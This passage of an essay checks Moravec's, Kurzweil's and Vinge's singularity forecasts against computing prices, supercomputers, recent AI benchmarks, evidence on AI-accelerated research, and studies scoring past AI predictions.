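A comparison over two decades depends less on this year's prices. Moravec recalls that in 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars and measured their speed at over 10^13 operations per second. In single precision, the RTX 5090 does about 9,500 times as many operations per dollar as that cluster, a doubling every 20 months or so. But the usual supercomputer benchmark uses double precision, in which the gain is only about 150-fold, a doubling every three years. Gamers have little use for double precision, so Nvidia has little reason to provide it.

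Memory has fallen furthest behind. Moravec thought a mind needs 100 terabytes of memory. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, about 1/3,000 of that, and even the 500-gigabyte drive in the $7,609.50 computer would hold 1/200 of it.

### Kurzweil's curve

Kurzweil's forecast for the price of computing has done much worse than Moravec's. The formula in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* gives 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000 in about 2023, and about 2 × 10^17 by late 2026. An RTX 5080 at $2,000 provides 2.8 × 10^13 single-precision FLOP/s per $1,000, nearly 8,000 times less than the late-2026 forecast.

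That comparison is somewhat unfair, because Kurzweil assumed circuits specialised for neural networks. Nvidia advertises 1,801 trillion "AI" operations per second for the RTX 5080, counting operations on four-bit numbers and assuming the chip can skip half of the calculations. By this count $1,000 buys 9 × 10^14 operations per second, still only about 1/240 of what the formula gives. Kurzweil's curve reached that level in 2019, so prices are about seven years behind his schedule by the most generous count and twelve years behind in single precision.

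He was more cautious in the main text of the same book. According to AI Impacts, he expected $1,000 to buy about 10^17 computations per second in the early 2030s, whereas his formula reaches that level by the end of 2025. The later date is still possible, but meeting it would take nearly seven more doublings, even starting from Nvidia's advertised figure.

Kurzweil also predicted in 1999 that by 2019 a whole computer costing about $6,000 in 2019 dollars would do 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. The $7,609.50 computer costs roughly the same after inflation, but in single precision it is about 190 times slower than he predicted.

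These misses do less damage to his date of 2029 because he has since lowered his estimate of the brain's computing power a hundredfold, from 10^16 to 10^14 calculations per second. One graphics card can reach the new figure, even though computing has not become as cheap as he predicted.

### The largest machines

LineShine, the Chinese machine that ran CerebroSim, is the fastest supercomputer in the November 2026 TOP500 ranking. It sustained 2.198 exaFLOP/s in double precision and used 42.22 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown as AI data centers* (2026). Its theoretical peak is 2.736 exaFLOP/s (TOP500, 2026). The American El Capitan is second, with a sustained 1.809 exaFLOP/s.

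The table compares estimates of the brain with LineShine's measured speed and with RTX 5090 cards at $6,599 each, running at their single-precision peak.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Graphics cards needed | Cost of the cards | LineShine's speed as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998; Kurzweil, 2024 | 10^14 | 1 | $6,600 | 22,000 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10^15 | 10 | $66,000 | 2,200 |
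| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | 96 | $630,000 | 220 |
| Carlsmith, top of the range from spikes and neurons | 10^17 | 950 | $6.3 million | 22 |
| Kurzweil's upload; Zanichelli and colleagues' human-scale simulation | 10^19 | 95,000 | $630 million | 0.22 |
| Reproducing each neuron's response in detail | 10^21 | 9.5 million | $63 billion | 0.002 |

By most estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain's function, the largest computers passed hardware parity long ago, and a small company could afford hardware that reaches it. A simulation with as many neurons as a brain would need more computing power than LineShine has, even in mixed precision, which makes the machine 3.6 times faster. But CerebroSim fitted on it because its event-driven program skips most of the work. The costs in the table are all too low in practice, because they leave out electricity and the other parts of the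 computer, and because CerebroSim reached only about 1 per cent of the machine's peak speed.

LineShine is far less efficient than a brain. By Moravec's estimate, it can do as much computing as 22,000 brains, but it uses about 100 times the 440 kilowatts that they would use.

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for brain emulation set a budget of $1 million and estimated that this might buy enough processing to run a spiking neural network model of the brain by 2019. In late 2026, $1 million buys about 150 graphics cards with a combined speed of 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is about 60 times too slow. The faster of the roadmap's two hardware trends has therefore failed. The slower one, which gave 2042, is holding up. If processing per dollar improves tenfold every 6.4 years, $1 million would buy enough in about 2038, or 2045 if the model needs ten times as much processing as the roadmap estimated.

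Supercomputer rankings now leave out most of the world's computing. The November Top500 list has only 27 new machines, the fewest since the list began in 1993, and the combined speed of all 500 grew by just 4.4 per cent in six months. Meanwhile, AI companies have been buying the chips. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI, in which the largest known AI data centres have the equivalent of 15.8 million Nvidia H100 chips. Each H100 does about 10^15 operations per second in half precision.

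Together the chips could do about 1.6 × 10^22 operations per second, enough arithmetic for 1,600 human-scale simulations or one emulation at the roadmap's electrophysiology level. But they are spread over 96 sites, and more chips would not supply the missing wiring data.

### AI systems and Vinge's window

In his abstract, Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist by 2023, but that year passed without any such intelligence. His wider window, 2005 to 2030, has about four years left. The systems that might reach superhuman intelligence by then are large artificial neural networks trained on text, images and computer code. They don't simulate a brain, so their progress is evidence about whether computers can match human performance, but almost no evidence about whether they can simulate a brain.

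METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks a model can handle. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. The figure for GPT-4 in 2023 was about three and a half minutes. By May 2026 METR could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, because METR's tasks don't give reliable results beyond that length.

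How far this trend goes by the end of 2030 depends on the doubling time. Starting from METR's March 2026 test of Mythos Preview, the horizon would reach a little over two years of full-time work if it doubled every seven months, its average pace from 2019 to 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts the recent doubling time at about four months, and at that pace the horizon would reach more than 150 years. No one has a test for tasks that long, and a system with that horizon would still fail at half of them.

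AI models have reached near-perfect scores on other tests even faster. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard research-level mathematics problems, was about 5 per cent in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 per cent fourteen months later. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the set between them and cut it from 50 problems to 43, but the corrections can explain only a small part of the rise.

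ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can work out unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5 per cent. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7 per cent when run with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory of the session. The foundation uses the lower score to compare Astra with other models, and doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

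The case that Vinge's forecast may come true on time rests on the speed of recent progress. The best AI scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3 rose from about 5 per cent or less to over 60 per cent within fourteen months. At that rate, much could change in the four years that remain. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose median expert does not expect AGI until 2050, has warned that recent results suggest its experts substantially underestimate progress.

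Sceptics can reply that all these tests have definite, checkable answers, unlike much of what people do. Even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would only match human performance. The AI researcher Yann LeCun goes further, calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). His argument is harder to defend than it was two years ago, but the test results don't refute it, because nobody has shown that skill at such tests leads to a person's breadth and lasting memory.

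Vinge's definition of superhuman intelligence also makes his forecast hard to judge. Deep Blue would have met it in 1997 if being better than any human at one thing were enough, but no system yet exceeds people at nearly everything. By that stricter standard, 2030 looks early but no longer absurd.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The third step of Vinge's argument, in which machines build better machines at shorter and shorter intervals, has some support from AI companies' reports about their own work. Anthropic says that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. In September it published an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings.

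Anthropic also found no sustained twofold acceleration, which is consistent with Claude's 26 per cent share of the work. If Claude did that share instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would take 74 per cent of the time, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. To double the pace this way, AI would have to do half of the work instantly. AI could also speed up the work that people still lead, but they would have to wait for experiments to run, as More told Vinge in 1998.

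Measurements from outside the companies are less dramatic. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one score, the best systems' rate of improvement nearly doubled in 2024 and has been steady at about 14 points a year since that September. If AI were already greatly speeding up its own development, the rate should have risen again in 2026. It might still rise, since a model takes months to develop and test.

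Kirgis and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), giving AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that AI agents are better at writing code than at judging which results are worth having.

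Cunningham and others conclude in a September 2026 paper that the feedback loops are not yet self-sustaining. A loop could be real but not self-sustaining if progress would slow once companies stopped adding people and chips. Another paper from the same month, by more than 20 researchers, tentatively extrapolates that AI could carry out research projects lasting months by mid-2028, according to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (September 2026). So far, the evidence supports Good's claim that machines can help design better machines, but not his claim that an explosion must follow.

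### Scoring Kurzweil

Kurzweil's record can be checked because he has published long lists of dated predictions, which few other forecasters have done. In an early count, reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he judged 89 of 108 predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* "entirely correct" and another 13 essentially correct. He later reviewed 147 predictions for the same year in *How My Predictions Are Faring*. He told Fortune (2017) that 86 per cent were correct and 78 per cent were right to the year, and named self-driving cars as a miss. Dan Luu, who has compared the records of many futurists, notes that others often repeat the 86 per cent figure.

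Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted people other than Kurzweil to judge Kurzweil's predictions. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, he divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and had nine volunteers rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group of volunteers rated them separately. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 predictions for 2019, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the percentages.

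| Who scored | Predictions | Wholly or mostly right | Wholly or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, first count | 108 for 2009 | 94% | At most 6% |
| Kurzweil, second count | 147 for 2009 | 86% | At most 14% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Second group of volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 67% |

Part of the gap comes from how the predictions are divided and interpreted. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer judged the first half false and the second half true, but only trivially so. Someone who splits a passage differently, or reads "in use" as "in use somewhere", will get a different total. But the gap is too wide for these differences to explain all of it, and Kurzweil had an obvious interest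 in reading his own words generously.

Armstrong thought even 30 per cent was much better than chance, since many of the predictions were quite specific. But nobody knows what chance would be, because no one else made a comparable list in 1999. It would also help to know how many of the correct predictions any well-informed person would have made. The prediction for 2019 that the volunteers rated most accurate was that a human underclass would still be an issue.

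The kind of mistake matters more than the total. All the volunteers rejected five of the predictions for 2019, all about virtual reality and convincing contact at a distance. A reader of Armstrong's results pointed out in 2020 that Kurzweil had also expected carbon nanotubes to replace silicon chips. The reader added that several of his software predictions, such as live captions and translation apps, had come true only in the previous few years. Kurzweil seems to have been better at predicting software than hardware and biology. That record mildly supports his prediction that a machine will match people by 2029, but it counts against his prediction that people will connect their brains to it by 2045.

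### The record of AI forecasts

Good's prediction of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 failed too, but he had called it only "more probable than not", and predictions made with that level of confidence should fail fairly often. It would take many forecasts to judge whether people can predict this kind of event at all.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each date to a single year, taking the middle of any range. The years varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. Predictors most often chose a date 15 to 25 years ahead. Fifteen of the predictions had already failed, and these showed much the same pattern as the others.

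Vinge's forecast fits the usual pattern well, since the middle of his window, 2017, was 24 years away when he wrote. Moravec's 1998 forecast and Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 were both for about 30 years ahead, so the two men who relied most on hardware trends chose somewhat longer periods than usual.

Armstrong and Sotala also concluded, mistakenly, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and many people have repeated this. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that their data had no column for who was an expert. They had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of a model or an argument, so the same people, including Good, Moravec and Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Both accepted the correction, and Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them.

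| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working towards AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ a good deal. People who work on AGI expect it soonest, perhaps because they know more or because people who expect it soon are more likely to choose that work. The numbers are too small to tell why, and they don't show which group is right.

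Armstrong and Sotala's theoretical criticism doesn't depend on the faulty column. They distinguished progress by "grind", which takes a lot of work and money, from progress by insight, which nobody can schedule. Forecasters who argue that AI will come once computers are fast enough assume that only grind is left, and most don't defend that assumption. Armstrong and Sotala thought the 2008 roadmap for brain emulation was one of the few forecasts to argue convincingly that only grind remained.

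Nearly the opposite has happened since then. AI companies have made great progress by spending more on chips and data, though new ideas also helped. Emulation has stalled on working out what a neuron does from how it looks, a problem the roadmap left open.

Many people suspect that forecasters predict AI will arrive just within their own lifetimes. The writer Kevin Kelly named this the Maes-Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. Armstrong and Sotala tested it on 55 predictions for which they could estimate when the forecaster would die. Only 12, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of that date. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* checked a later version of the data for a link with age. If the law held, older people should expect AI much sooner than younger people do, but the correlation between age and the predicted number of years until AI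 was -0.017, practically zero.

The law may still apply to forecasts of uploading, since people might hope uploading would save them from death. According to Kelly, Maes once collected public predictions of when people could transfer their minds to computers, and found that each date fell around the forecaster's seventieth birthday. Nobody kept her data, so no one can check the result. At least one forecast of emulation doesn't fit the pattern. The median date from Sandberg's model is 2064, when Sandberg, born in 1972, would be 92.
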